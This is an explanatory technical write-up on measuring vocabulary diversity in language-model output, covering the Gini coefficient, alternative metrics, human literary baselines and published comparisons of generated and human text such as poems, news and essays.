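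A simpler method is to calculate G for each output over the shared vocabulary, average the results and subtract the pooled G. The difference distinguishes X (0) from Y (0.50), but it can also be 0 for outputs that differ. For example, the outputs "a a a b" and "a a b b" have G values of 0.25 and 0, and their pooled counts of 5 and 3 give a G of 0.125, which is the average of the two. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between these outputs is 0.03, and it is 0 only if the distributions are identical, as *Hierarchical Multiclass Decompositions with Application to Authorship Determination* (2010) notes.

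The difference is zero whenever two outputs rank their words in the same order, because pooling them does not change any word's rank, and the pooled G equals the average of their separate G values. Outputs in the same language partly share a ranking, since words such as *the* and *of* are near the top of almost every list.

Economists also divide inequality by groups of households, which for text would be groups of words, such as function words and all other words. Komarova studies this for three people, two of whom form a group. Suppose the two have incomes of 5 and 0, and the third person has 5. Subtracting the group's Gini coefficient, weighted by its share of the population, from the overall Gini coefficient leaves 0, even though the group's average income is 2.5 and the third person's is 5. The Theil index splits exactly into inequality within groups and inequality between them if each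 group is weighted by its share of total income.

### Word order, gibberish and synonyms

G and the Jensen-Shannon divergence both ignore word order, so shuffling the words within each output turns a readable story into nonsense without changing either value. Readable sentences can also have the same word counts but describe different events, as in "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog." A model can build every sentence on the same pattern and still have varied word counts if it changes the nouns and verbs.

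Gibberish can have a very low G. Suppose a program writes 100,000 words, picking each one with equal probability from a list of 10,000. Each word occurs about ten times, with small differences due to chance, and G is about 0.18. The varied corpus above, with the same number of types and nearly the same length, has a G of 0.80. Entropy has the same weakness, since it is higher for the gibberish (about 9.16) than for the varied corpus (about 6.61).

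Guo, Shang and Clavel (2024), in *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models*, saw a related effect in a real model, OLMo. Before training, OLMo generates random tokens, and its lexical diversity was exceptionally high. They measured diversity as the proportion of different words and short word sequences, not as a Gini coefficient. Diversity dropped sharply by the first checkpoint they tested, after 2 billion tokens of training. They argue that diversity is worth measuring only in text of at least basic quality. A fall in G may therefore mean that a model has become less coherent, so someone has to read the text before calling it more varied.

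Word counts are also poor at detecting when a model retells one plot in different words. Tevet and Berant built examples of this kind of repetition by asking people to write five different responses to a prompt, then choose one and rephrase it five times. One prompt is a question about what someone missed in the first 20 minutes. The varied responses range from "Nothing, really." to "Why do you even care?", while the rephrased ones all mean that little happened.

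G is 0.11 for the five varied responses and 0.15 for the five rephrased ones, so the repetitive set has the higher value. But changing "Not anything that important" to "Nothing that important", which adds no new idea, lowers the G of the rephrased set to 0.09 and reverses the ranking.

Larger samples would make G more stable, but G would still not measure meaning. Guo and colleagues compared six models on five tasks and found a correlation of −0.14 between their measures of lexical diversity and diversity of meaning, so a model can use a rich vocabulary and still express few ideas.

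### When a change in G is informative

G is better suited to detecting a vocabulary that has narrowed across many prompts. Suppose a reference corpus follows Zipf's law with 10,000 types, so that the 100 most frequent words make up 53% of running words. In a model's answers to the same prompts, that share is 58%, and all other words are proportionately less frequent. If the sample is large enough to contain all 10,000 types, G rises from 0.796 to 0.817.

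G also rises when a model overuses words that are normally rare. Guo and colleagues cite evidence that academic writing has shifted towards words that language models prefer. Suppose ten rare words in the reference corpus each come to make up 1% of the running words, and all other words lose the same proportion of their share. G rises from 0.796 to 0.815, but Simpson concentration falls from 0.017 to 0.015 because the most frequent words have lost some of their share. G is the better measure here, since the fall in Simpson concentration wrongly suggests that the text has become more diverse.

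Such comparisons are valid only if the texts answer the same prompts, with the same number of answers per prompt. The prompts matter because a request for a poem about rain makes *rain* frequent in anyone's answer. With many different prompts, words that are frequent throughout are more likely to reflect a habit of the model. The number of answers matters because one answer to each of a thousand prompts covers more topics than a thousand answers to one prompt, even if the model would repeat itself when asked again. Guo and colleagues distinguish diversity among answers to the same prompt (per-input) from diversity among answers to different prompts (across-input), and they measure the second.

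The corpora being compared must match in both total length and the length of individual outputs. Two corpora can each have 100,000 running words even if one consists of 100 long stories and the other of 1,000 short ones, in which case the second has more openings and endings. Guo and colleagues control the total by drawing 40,000 items at random for each calculation. Cutting all answers to a prompt to a common length controls the length of each output, but it removes the answers' endings.

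Comparing G between models requires counting the same unit for each. Each model's own tokens won't work because models split words differently. The comparison also has to use the same vocabulary convention, either the types observed in each text or a fixed list, and this choice can determine the result. Suppose a model never uses the 5,000 rarest of the 10,000 reference types and uses the 100 most frequent words more often instead. G falls only from 0.796 to 0.795 when calculated over observed types, which leaves out the missing words, but it rises to 0.898 when calculated over the fixed list of 10,000 types.

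A higher G under all these conditions is good evidence that a model concentrates its running words on fewer types than the reference does. Only a comparison of separate outputs can show whether the model repeats its answers, and a higher G is not evidence that it does.

### Comparing outputs with one another

The simplest comparisons use n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive words. Distinct-n is the number of different n-grams in a set of outputs divided by the total number of n-grams. For n = 1 it is the type-token ratio, which is 0.5 for both X and Y. Distinct-2 separates the two models, because X has the pair "a b" twice, which gives 0.5, while Y has two different pairs, which gives 1.

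But distinct-n can also fall because of repetition inside one output. If Y's answers were "a a a a" and "b b b b", only two of their six word pairs would be different, and distinct-2 would be 0.33 even though the answers share no words. Self-BLEU avoids this by scoring how many n-grams each output shares with the others, so a high average means that the outputs resemble each other. Both measures depend on wording, so they can miss a plot retold in synonyms.

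Embedding distance is meant to compare meaning. A model such as Sentence-BERT turns each sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. Guo and colleagues take every pair of embeddings, calculate 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them, halve it and average the results:

semantic diversity = average over all pairs of (1 − cosine similarity) / 2

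The average difference between pairs of outputs does not show how the outputs cluster. If ten outputs consist of two stories, each told five times, 25 of the 45 pairs still differ, and the average can equal that of ten stories that are all moderately different from one another.

Tevet and Berant tested how well such measures separate sets of varied texts from sets of rephrasings. For completions of three-word prompts, the best possible cutoff on distinct-n classified 68% of the sets correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Sentence-BERT reached 81%, and human ratings of diversity reached 89%. Embeddings therefore help with synonyms but are less accurate than human ratings.

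In a third method, from *I've Seen How This Goes*, Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026) give a base language model the prompt and a series of responses, and measure the surprise of each response given the earlier ones. Surprise is the negative log of the probability the model assigns to the response, in bits per byte. If the responses repeat a pattern, the later ones are easier to predict and their surprise drops. The order of the responses affects the result, so they average over many random orders and use the value for the last response.

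Surprise alone would reward gibberish, which stays unpredictable however much of it the base model has read. Khoriaty and colleagues therefore multiply it by a coherence term, which is higher when the base model finds each response plausible on its own. They tried the score on constructed sets of ten responses, with these results for the base model Qwen2.5-3B:

| Constructed set | Surprise at the last response | Coherence | Score |
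|---|---|---|---|
| Random characters | 6.68 | 0.007 | 0.05 |
| Several formats, words scrambled | 1.40 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Several formats, coherent | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.19 |
| Paraphrases of one response | 0.16 | 0.58 | 0.09 |
| Coherent and incoherent responses mixed | 0.91 | 0.46 | 0.41 |

The score is low for random characters and for paraphrases, two cases in which word counts can mislead. But it ranks scrambled text above coherent text in the same range of formats, and it ranks the mixed set highest. Khoriaty and colleagues intended neither result. With GPT-2, an older and smaller model, coherent text scores above scrambled text (0.26 against 0.19), so the result depends on the model used.

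The score also depends on the number of responses. With enough examples, the base model learns to predict even a varied set, so a model would look less diverse with 50 responses than with ten. Response length also matters, because text becomes easier to predict as a response goes on. When Khoriaty and colleagues compared real models, for each prompt they drew ten responses from each model and truncated them all to the same number of bytes. They dropped the 111 of their 300 prompts for which that length was below 50 bytes.

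## Gini coefficients of human writing

Word frequencies in human writing are very uneven. In the 15 literary works that Frahm and Shepelyansky analysed, G lies between 0.91 and 0.94 on reduced counts, which corresponds to 0.76 to 0.93 on plain counts. A G of 0.85 in a model's output therefore does not by itself indicate monotony. Interpreting it requires a comparison with human texts of the same length, language and kind.

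### An indicator of vocabulary richness

Quantitative linguists applied the Gini coefficient to texts long before anyone applied it to the output of language models. They use it as an indicator of vocabulary richness, which is roughly how many different words a text uses and how little it repeats them. *Word Frequency Studies* (Popescu, Altmann and colleagues, 2009) proposes a range of indicators based on word frequencies and calculates them for 20 languages. *QUITA*, a free text analysis program by Kubát and Matlach, includes the Gini coefficient among 13 indicators of "frequency structure", along with entropy and the type-token ratio.

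Quantitative linguists usually calculate the observed-type Gini, G, on plain counts and interpret a higher value as a poorer vocabulary. A text that never repeats a word has a G of 0, which they take as the greatest possible richness. This interpretation assumes a natural text, since text B above also has a G of 0.

Richness in this sense is a property of a text, not its author. Most adults know far more words than they use in any one piece of writing, and the topic and purpose determine which appear. A low G for *Faust* therefore doesn't show that Goethe knew more words than Dickens.

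Coats's online tool also gives the G of a whole human-written text if the user selects that text twice. Its built-in texts include novels, US presidents' inaugural addresses and the Brown Corpus of American English.

### Fifteen literary works and a national corpus

Frahm and Shepelyansky published Gini coefficients (G) for ten works in English, one each in French, German, Italian, Russian and Spanish, and the American National Corpus. The mean G of all 16 data sets is 0.931. The individual works range from 0.910 to 0.944, and the corpus has a G of 0.967.

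All these values come from reduced counts, in which every word's count is one lower than in the text. The last column of the table gives the values for plain counts, which the paper does not report. They come from multiplying each G in the paper by 1 minus the type-token ratio, as explained earlier.

| Work | Running words | Types | G on reduced counts | G on plain counts (converted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
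| Woolf, *Mrs. Dalloway* | 63,958 | 7,055 | 0.918 | 0.817 |
| Asimov, *I, Robot* | 70,704 | 7,323 | 0.910 | 0.816 |
| Twain, *Tom Sawyer* | 71,221 | 7,305 | 0.915 | 0.821 |
| Orwell, *1984* | 103,731 | 8,964 | 0.915 | 0.836 |
| Melville, *Moby Dick* | 215,304 | 17,406 | 0.921 | 0.847 |
| Dickens, *David Copperfield* | 356,285 | 14,159 | 0.934 | 0.897 |
| Tolkien, *The Lord of the Rings* | 518,645 | 13,928 | 0.930 | 0.905 |
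| Austen, complete novels | 722,747 | 14,923 | 0.937 | 0.918 |
| King James Bible | 789,668 | 12,765 | 0.944 | 0.929 |
| Shakespeare, complete works | 909,658 | 26,866 | 0.941 | 0.913 |
| Hugo, *Les Misérables* (French) | 67,100 | 12,865 | 0.940 | 0.760 |
| Goethe, *Faust I* (German) | 77,007 | 13,734 | 0.926 | 0.761 |
| Dante, *Divine Comedy* (Italian) | 97,209 | 13,603 | 0.931 | 0.801 |
| Cervantes, *Don Quixote* (Spanish) | 377,633 | 22,705 | 0.944 | 0.887 |
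| Tolstoy, *War and Peace* (Russian) | 451,496 | 50,869 | 0.929 | 0.824 |
| American National Corpus | 18,300,430 | 293,867 | 0.967 | 0.951 |

The conversion changes how the works rank by G. *Faust* has a higher G than *I, Robot* on reduced counts but a clearly lower one on plain counts, although the two texts are similar in length. Each distinct word occurs 5.6 times on average in *Faust* and 9.7 times in *I, Robot*. Subtracting 1 reduces the smaller average by a larger proportion, so it raises G by 22% for *Faust* and 12% for *I, Robot*. If a high G is read as a sign of monotony, which text seems more monotonous depends on the convention.

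The conversion also widens the range of the single works about fivefold, from 0.034 to 0.169. Frahm and Shepelyansky cite the narrow range as one argument for a physical model of word frequencies. They hypothesise that the words of a text interact through grammar and meaning, much as particles do, until their frequencies reach a thermal equilibrium. Physicists find the same kind of equilibrium in light travelling through optical fibres. At equilibrium, a large share of the types would collect at the lowest energy level, which corresponds to words that occur only once or twice.

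The model's curves follow the data closely, but each curve has two adjustable parameters, and Frahm and Shepelyansky set one of them so that the model has the same G as the text. The close fit therefore can't explain why literary works have the G values they do. The narrow range of G that the model is meant to explain also depends partly on the decision to subtract 1.

Their comparison with wealth also depends on how words are counted. They report that words are more unequally distributed than the world's wealth, which had a G of 0.843 in 2021, but on plain counts eight of the 15 works fall below that value. Even so, a few words make up much of every text. In *Mrs. Dalloway*, the most frequent 1% of types, about 70 words, account for 56% of all reduced counts. Most of them are presumably function words.

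### Longer books have higher values

Among the English works, G on plain counts rises almost steadily with length. It averages 0.818 for the three shortest and 0.920 for the three longest, which are nearly 12 times as long. That is a rise of roughly 0.03 for each doubling of length. The increase can't be due to length alone, because two of the three longest are collected works and the Bible is a collection of books by many authors.

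Vocabulary size also affects G. *Moby Dick* is much shorter than *David Copperfield* but has about 3,200 more types, and its G is 0.05 lower. Of two texts of the same length, the one with more types has a lower average count per type, which tends to lower G on plain counts. In the Zipf calculation above, a larger vocabulary raises G because the text also gets longer.

The conversion formula also limits G on plain counts to at most 1 minus the type-token ratio, because G on reduced counts cannot exceed 1. A text of 500 running words with 250 types therefore has a G of at most 0.50, however unevenly it uses those types. Most single answers from a language model cannot reach the values in the table.

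Length also affects comparisons of speech. *Is Trump's Vocabulary Poor?* (Labbé, Labbé and Savoy, 2026) compared candidates in US presidential debates, using 68 transcripts from 1960 to 2024. In the first debate of 2024, Donald Trump used 1,184 types in 8,064 running words, while Joe Biden used 1,193 types in 6,729. Biden's vocabulary was richer, since he used more types in less text. Measuring how much richer requires an estimate of how many types Trump would have used in 6,729 words.

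Drawing words at random from Trump's transcript gives too high an estimate. Labbé and colleagues found that random draws, which ignore how topical words cluster, overestimated the number of types in the middle of the transcript by more than 10%. They found the same bias in every US presidential debate since 1960. Their own model divides the vocabulary into two parts. General words turn up as they would in random draws, while specialised words arrive at a constant rate:

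expected types = p × V × u + (1 − p) × (V − sum of V_i × (1 − u)^i)

Here u is the share of the text spoken so far, V_i is the number of types that occur i times in the whole text, and p is the share of specialised vocabulary. Labbé and colleagues choose the p that best fits the observed growth of the vocabulary. For Trump in this debate, p is 0.27. Under the model, he would have used 1,062 types in a text as long as Biden's, 11% fewer than Biden used.

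They did not calculate G, but their counts show how much length could affect it. If both speakers had a G of 0.90 on reduced counts, Trump's G on plain counts would be 0.77 and Biden's would be 0.74. Cutting Trump's speech to Biden's length would lower Trump's G to 0.76, so about a third of the difference would come from Trump having spoken longer.

### Inflection and counting rules

On plain counts, each of the five works in other languages has a lower G than the English works closest to it in length. The gap is smallest for *Don Quixote* (0.887, against 0.897 for *David Copperfield*) and largest for *War and Peace* (0.824, against 0.905 for *The Lord of the Rings*). Tolstoy's novel has more than three and a half times as many types as Tolkien's, though it is somewhat shorter.

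Inflection probably accounts for much of this. A Russian noun's ending depends on its role in the sentence, and a program that compares spellings counts each form as a separate type. German has six forms of the definite article where English has only *the*, so the most frequent English word corresponds to several less frequent German ones. But one work per language is weak evidence. *Faust* and the *Divine Comedy* are in verse, unlike most of the English works, and *War and Peace* contains passages in French, which add more types.

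Lemmatisation reduces the effect of inflection by replacing every word with its dictionary form. Matlach (2014), in *Kvantitativně lingvistický software*, gives the example of the Czech forms *veverce*, *veverko* and *veverkou*, which all become *veverka* (squirrel). The number of running words stays the same and the number of types falls, but G can rise or fall. If the three forms occur once each and one other word occurs three times, merging them changes the counts from 1, 1, 1 and 3 to 3 and 3, and G falls from 0.25 to 0. If all four types occur twice, merging gives 6 and 2, and G rises from 0 to 0.25.

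Lemmatisation is also prone to error. The Czech word *stát* can mean "to stand" or "state", and *století* can mean "century" or "hundred-year-old", so a program has to use context to find the right dictionary form. Matlach notes that mistakes in splitting a text into words carry over into the list of types and get worse there. In an inflected language, G for human and machine text can therefore be compared only if the same program has processed both.

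### Many authors in one corpus

The American National Corpus has the highest G under either convention. Frahm and Shepelyansky suggest that this is because it mixes authors, and a small example shows how mixing could raise G. Suppose one writer uses *the* four times and *ship* twice, and another uses *the* four times and *law* twice. Each text has a G of 0.17. In the pooled corpus, *the* occurs eight times and the other two words still occur twice each, so G is 0.33. If the first writer had instead continued alone, using *the* eight times and *ship* four times in total, G would have stayed at 0.17.

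The pooled corpus in this example has both a richer vocabulary and a higher G. This matters for comparisons with language models because a human corpus usually has many authors, while one model's output resembles a single author's work in some respects. The human corpus could have a higher G simply because its authors write about different things.

It is doubtful that mixing authors explains the value for the American National Corpus. Its words occur about 62 times on average, almost exactly as often as those of the Bible, and its G is only 0.02 higher. It also has 23 times as many types, which under an exact Zipf law would alone raise G by about 0.05, more than the whole difference. Isolating the effect of authorship would require comparing a sample from many authors with an equally long sample from one author, ideally on the same range of topics.

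### How reliable the counts are

Frahm and Shepelyansky obtained the word counts for the 15 literary works with the help of ChatGPT. They do not say whether it wrote and ran a counting program, which can be accurate, or estimated the counts from the text, which may be far off. They also do not give the rules for capital letters, hyphens or apostrophes. However, they have published the counts, so anyone with the texts can check them. The counts for the American National Corpus come from the corpus's own website.

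The entry for *Les Misérables* is almost certainly incomplete. It has 67,100 running words, about as many as *Mrs. Dalloway*, although Hugo's novel fills five volumes. The low G of 0.760 on plain counts may partly reflect the shortness of the excerpt. The entry also has surprisingly many types, nearly twice as many as *Mrs. Dalloway*. French inflection could explain some of the difference, as could counting *l'homme* and *d'homme* as different words. This value is best left out of any baseline.

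Smaller differences in counting rules change G less. With Jurafsky and Martin's counts for Shakespeare, G on plain counts would be 0.908 instead of 0.913, assuming G on reduced counts stayed at 0.941. The same difference in rules could have a larger effect in shorter texts, because their type-token ratio is higher.

### Which values can serve as a baseline

For English books, the table supports these ranges for the observed-type Gini:

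| Length in running words | Works | G on plain counts | G on reduced counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64,000 to 104,000 | 4 | 0.82 to 0.84 | 0.91 to 0.92 |
| 215,000 to 519,000 | 3 | 0.85 to 0.91 | 0.92 to 0.93 |
| 723,000 to 910,000 | 3 | 0.91 to 0.93 | 0.94 |

Each row has so few works that a value slightly outside its range is not evidence that a text is unusual. A G of 0.90 on plain counts would be unusual for a novel-length text by a model, but ordinary for a text five times as long. The other languages have only one work each, which is too few to give a range.

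A baseline for a fixed vocabulary requires another conversion. With a reference list of 100,000 types that includes every word used in either *Mrs. Dalloway* or Shakespeare's works, G is 0.987 for *Mrs. Dalloway* and 0.977 for Shakespeare. This reverses their order on observed types, because Shakespeare's works use many more of the listed types.

These ranges also cover only literature, so they do not suit a pool of short chatbot answers, even if the pool is as long as *1984*. The baseline for such a pool should be human answers to the same prompts. The debates that Labbé and colleagues studied are close to a spoken version of this baseline, since the candidates answered questions on the same topics and had equal speaking time.

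With enough human texts, one can also judge how unusual a value is. *Scaling laws and fluctuations in the statistics of word frequencies* (2014) does this for the vocabulary of Wikipedia articles by comparing each article with the average of all articles of the same length. The comparison showed that Herdan's C is biased in favour of short articles. The same approach would work for G if one subtracted the average G of human texts of the same length and divided by their standard deviation. If the resulting scores are roughly normally distributed, a difference of more than 2.77 between two texts is significant at the 95% level. This threshold is the usual 1.96 multiplied by the square root of 2, because both texts vary by chance.

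## Comparisons of generated text with human corpora

Zhao, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Understanding Literary Texts by LLMs*, compared classical Chinese poems by people and by AI systems and found a higher Gini coefficient in the generated poems. Their study directly tests the idea that uneven counts indicate monotonous writing. Studies of news, essays and English poems used related indices, and some found the opposite.

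### Gini coefficients of Chinese poems

Zhao and colleagues counted how often each Chinese character occurs in several collections of poems and calculated G for each collection. The poems are Qilv, a traditional form with eight lines of seven characters each. Three of the collections came from AI systems: the online poetry generators ShiSanbai and JiuGe, and Singer, which two of the three researchers had helped to build.

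| Collection | G on characters |
|---|---|
| ShiSanbai (AI) | 0.57 |
| JiuGe (AI) | 0.54 |
| Singer (AI) | 0.53 |
| Historical poems that experts rated as good | 0.46 |
| Three historical schools of poetry | 0.46 each |
| Historical poems that experts rated as average or worse | 0.44 |
| Poems by famous authors | 0.44 |
| Other historical poems, many by lesser-known authors | 0.44 |
| 19 individual poets | 0.457 to 0.467 |

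Zhao and colleagues concluded that the content of current language models is monotonous and that its lack of diversity needs urgent attention. Their result describes poetry systems from 2024 or earlier.

The comparison has several strengths. Every Qilv has 56 characters, so the human and generated poems are equally long. Counting characters avoids having to decide where Chinese words begin and end. The researchers also chose poems on a wide range of themes for each collection, so it is less likely that one popular subject raised a value. The gap between the AI systems and the poets is also large compared with the differences among the poets. The values of the 19 poets, who lived in different periods from the Tang to the Qing dynasty, span only 0.01. Singer, the AI system with the lowest value, is 0.06 above Bai Juyi, the poet with the highest.

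### Whether sample size could explain the gap

Zhao and colleagues give neither the formula they used nor the number of poems in each collection, and both affect G.

The values most likely come from the observed-type Gini, which tends to rise with the size of the collection. A fixed-vocabulary G can never be lower than the share of the reference list that is missing from the text, so a G of 0.44 would require a list with at most 44% of its characters missing. That rules out a long dictionary or the full vocabulary of a language model.

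Fisher's log series gives a rough idea of how fast G could rise with sample size. Ecologists use this formula to describe how many species turn up once, twice, three times and so on in a sample. Applied to characters, the number of types that occur k times is proportional to x^k/k, and the total length of the sample is proportional to x/(1 − x), where x gets closer to 1 as the sample grows. G is 0.46 at x = 0.838, 0.53 at x = 0.906 and 0.57 at x = 0.935. A collection with a G of 0.46 would therefore reach 0.53 at a little under twice its size and 0.57 at a little under three times, with no change in the writing. Real characters may follow a different pattern, but the calculation shows that a moderate difference in size could produce the whole gap.

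The values for individual poets suggest, however, that the researchers controlled for collection size, at least in part. More than 9,000 poems by Lu You survive, but only about 600 by Li Shangyin, and both poets have a G of 0.461. Such close agreement would be surprising if the researchers had calculated G from all their Qilv rather than from samples of equal size. It is unknown whether the AI collections were also the same size. Anyone with the poems could control for size by drawing the same number at random from each collection and recalculating G.

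### What the gap says about monotony

If the gap is real, character use is more concentrated in the generated poems than in the human poems. This is evidence of a narrower range of expression, but weaker evidence of monotony than the paper's conclusion implies.

The human values do not follow the experts' judgements. The good poems have a G of 0.46 and the average or worse ones 0.44, so if a high G is a sign of monotony, the better poems are slightly more monotonous. The difference of 0.02 is small, but it is twice the range of the 19 poets. Diversity is not the same as quality, and a set of excellent poems can repeat images such as the moon and the autumn wind.

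The study also does not show that any system repeated itself, because the published G comes from pooled counts. Detecting repetition would require comparing the poems with one another, ideally several poems written in response to the same title.

The cause of the gap is also unknown. Zhao and colleagues trained a fine-tuned model and an aligned model from the 16-billion-parameter MOSS, but they used them to score poems, not to write the generated collections. They did not compare any of the three generators with its base model. The higher values could come from the base model, the poetry used for further training, alignment training or the generation settings, since a low temperature also favours the most likely characters.

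### More probable characters

A second measurement in the same study partly supports the finding. Zhao and colleagues tabulated how common each model token is in modern Chinese, classical Chinese and two forms of traditional poetry, then averaged these probabilities over the tokens of each collection. The average ranges from 5.34 to 5.77 for the human collections, and is 5.68 for JiuGe, 6.04 for ShiSanbai and 6.48 for Singer. The researchers attribute the higher values to language models' tendency to pick likely tokens.

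JiuGe's value is within the range of the human collections, though, and ShiSanbai's is within the range of the individual poets, whose highest value is Qu Dajun's 6.26. Only Singer's value is higher than every human value. Singer also has the lowest G of the three systems, so the two measures rank the generators differently.

This is possible because G depends on how unevenly a collection uses its characters, regardless of how common they are elsewhere. A system that often repeated a few unusual characters would have a high G and a low average probability. JiuGe may be such a system, because experts who reviewed its poems found wording that would seem odd to a native speaker.

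Zhao and colleagues also measured perplexity, which is lower when a language model finds a text easier to predict. For the base model, ShiSanbai's poems have a perplexity of 5.36, the lowest of any collection in the main comparison. Du Fu's poems, which are outside that comparison, have a perplexity of only 4.94. The researchers suspect that his famous poems were in the base model's pretraining data, so low perplexity can reflect familiarity rather than monotony.

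### News text

In *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory*, Zamaraeva, Flickinger and colleagues (2025) counted grammatical structures as well as words. The human texts are the opening paragraphs of *New York Times* articles from October 2023 to January 2024. Six models from 2023 (four sizes of LLaMA, one Falcon and one Mistral) generated continuations from each article's headline and first three words. All six models were released before the articles were published, so the articles cannot have been in their training data.

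The researchers analysed every sentence with the English Resource Grammar, a hand-built computer grammar that can analyse about 94% of well-edited English. They then counted grammatical constructions, such as relative clauses, noun compounds and the joining of a subject to its verb, in the way one would count words, and calculated the Shannon entropy of each corpus from these counts.

| Corpus | Entropy of constructions | Entropy of word classes |
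|---|---|---|
| Human articles | 3.342 | 4.727 |
| Six models, lowest value | 3.221 (Falcon) | 4.700 (Falcon) |
| Six models, highest value | 3.284 (LLaMA 65B) | 4.877 (LLaMA 13B) |

Human writers used a more diverse mix of constructions than any of the models did. If the entropies were calculated with natural logarithms, the human value corresponds to about 28 equally frequent constructions, compared with 25 to 27 for the models. The difference is reliable but modest. It arises because people more often use rarer devices, such as participial clauses ("having tried that, ..."), than the models, which rely more on the basic parts of a clause.

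The result reverses for word classes, where five of the six models have a higher entropy than the human writers. These classes are much finer than "noun" or "verb". The word *law*, for instance, belongs to one class in ordinary use and to another in "a law that...", where a clause completes its meaning. Zamaraeva and colleagues do not explain the reversal. They also report the Gini-Simpson index, which rises with diversity and gives the same rankings as entropy.

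The human text also has a larger vocabulary. The grammar lists each word once for every grammatical use, and Zamaraeva and colleagues report that people used roughly twice as many of these entries as any single model. Their table supports this only for entries that appear in one text and not the other. In samples of 25,000 sentences, 5,302 entries occur only in the human text and 2,745 occur only in LLaMA 65B's. The human sample therefore has about 2,600 more entries in total, which is less than twice as many as the model's. Human sentences are also longer on average, so the same number of sentences contains more words in total and gives people more chances to use a new one.

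A sample pooled from all six models has a larger vocabulary than the human text, which changes the ranking again. It lacks 1,721 of the entries in the human text but has 2,398 that the human text lacks. That change is surprisingly large for a sample of the same size, so the sampling method would be worth checking. But the entropy of constructions in the pooled sample is 3.265, lower than that of LLaMA 65B alone, because the same constructions are common in all the models' text.

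The human corpus combines the work of many journalists. Zamaraeva and colleagues compared 12 of them individually and found that they differed more from one another than from the models, while the models were all very similar. A model's grammar thus resembles an average of many writers. An index calculated for one model at a time would not show the similarity between models.

### Essays by people and ChatGPT

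The clearest result in favour of models comes from essays. *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?* (Kendro, Maloney and Jarvis, 2025) compared essays by 240 people with essays by four versions of ChatGPT (3.5, 4, 4.5 and o4 mini). The participants' education ranged from high school to a doctorate, and half were native speakers of English. They wrote at least 250 words on whether broad knowledge is better than specialisation, and each version of ChatGPT answered the same question 30 times.

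The researchers first replaced every word with its dictionary form, then calculated several measures for each essay separately. The table gives the averages.

| Measure | ChatGPT essays | Human essays |
|---|---|---|
| Running words | 466 | 273 |
| Types | 249 | 131 |
| Types in an average 50-word stretch | 42.99 | 38.49 |
| Evenness, from Shannon entropy | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Repetition within 20 words | 6.87 | 16.39 |

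The models' text is more diverse on every measure. The difference in length does not explain this. The ChatGPT essays are longer, which would normally lower their type-token ratio, yet the average ChatGPT essay has about 0.54 types per running word, compared with 0.48 for the average human essay. The models' text is also more diverse on the measure based on 50-word stretches, which largely removes the effect of length.

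Kendro and colleagues did not calculate G, but their averages suggest that it would be lower for the models than for people, the reverse of the result for Chinese poems. Evenness is slightly higher in the models' essays, and G on plain counts cannot exceed 1 minus the type-token ratio, a limit of about 0.46 for ChatGPT and 0.52 for people.

The two groups are more distinct than the small difference in evenness suggests. In short essays most words occur only once or twice, so evenness is close to its maximum of 1 for everyone. A classifier that used evenness and three other measures, none of them the essay's length or number of types, correctly identified 70 of 72 unseen essays. Lexical measures can therefore distinguish machine text from human text very well, even when the machine text is more diverse.

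None of these measures compares one essay with another, so the study is evidence against repetition *within* ChatGPT's essays but not against mode collapse. The human essays may also be less varied than their writers could have made them, since participants received a flat fee and the researchers suggest that some may have hurried.

### Rare words and vocabulary size

Kudryavtseva and Kovalevskii (2025), in *Comparative Statistical Analysis of Word Frequencies in Human-Written and AI-Generated Texts*, also studied essays, but their results were less favourable to models. In their first comparison, 800 students and the model Nous-Hermes-Llama2 responded to the same prompt, which asked for a letter to a newspaper about the effects of computers. The model wrote 800 letters at a temperature of 0.7.

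Words outside the 1,000 most frequent made up 10.4% of the average student's letter but 4.4% of the model's. The model also used fewer different words, but its corpus is shorter. Judging from the counts and percentages for the most frequent words, the students wrote about 284,000 words in total and the model about 227,000, so the students had 25% more text in which to use new words.

Spelling mistakes also enlarge the students' vocabulary, since a program counts each misspelling as a new type. In one barely legible letter, where "technology" is spelled several ways, 57.6% of the words are rare. Kudryavtseva and Kovalevskii checked 20 letters and found mistakes in all of them. Mistakes made up at most 4% of the words in 17 letters and 8%, 9% and 11% in the other three, so the average is at most 4.8%. If every mistake counted as a rare word, mistakes could account for most of the 6-percentage-point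 gap between students and model. The researchers consider the effect of mistakes real but not decisive, and recommend repeating the comparison with corrected texts.

The gap almost disappeared in the second comparison, which used 1,000 student essays on many subjects. ChatGPT wrote one essay of similar length for each, using a prompt derived from the student's essay. Rare words made up 30.4% of the student essays and 29% of ChatGPT's. A classifier that used only this share was right 51.3% of the time, about as often as guessing, down from 83.5% in the first comparison.

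The model, the students and the subjects all changed between the two comparisons, so we can't conclude that the first model kept repeating one letter and that varied prompts fixed the problem. The figures do show how much the choice of prompts matters. The share of rare words in human writing rose from 10.4% to 30.4%, a far larger change than either difference between people and models.

The overall shape of the word counts is also inconsistent across the two comparisons. Kudryavtseva and Kovalevskii fitted the formula c/(r + b)^a to the frequencies, where r is a word's rank. Frequencies generally fall more steeply at high ranks when a is larger. The exponent a is larger for human text in the first comparison (1.235 against 1.035) and larger for model text in the second (1.403 against 1.085). The exponents are not strictly comparable because b also differs, but they don't support the idea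 that machine text has a characteristic steepness.

English poems show a much larger gap in vocabulary, even with newer models. *Characterizing Human-Likeness in AI Generated Poetry* (Biswas, Tabassum and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,513 poems by 11 people. For each of these, GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 3.3-70B and Qwen 3-32B each wrote a poem on one of 20 themes after seeing two examples by the same person. The researchers removed very common words such as *the* before counting.

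| Source | Running words | Types | Type-token ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 105,077 | 13,574 | 0.129 |
| Qwen 3-32B | 122,180 | 8,480 | 0.069 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 144,904 | 6,818 | 0.047 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 164,209 | 5,868 | 0.036 |

The unequal lengths exaggerate the differences in type-token ratio, but they cannot explain the smaller vocabularies, because all three models wrote more than the people did and still used far fewer types. The models had imitated the human authors and covered a range of themes, so this is good evidence that their vocabulary was narrower on this task. The exact size of the gap is less certain, since many of the human poems came from social media, and frequent phrases such as "love u" suggest that informal spellings added some types.

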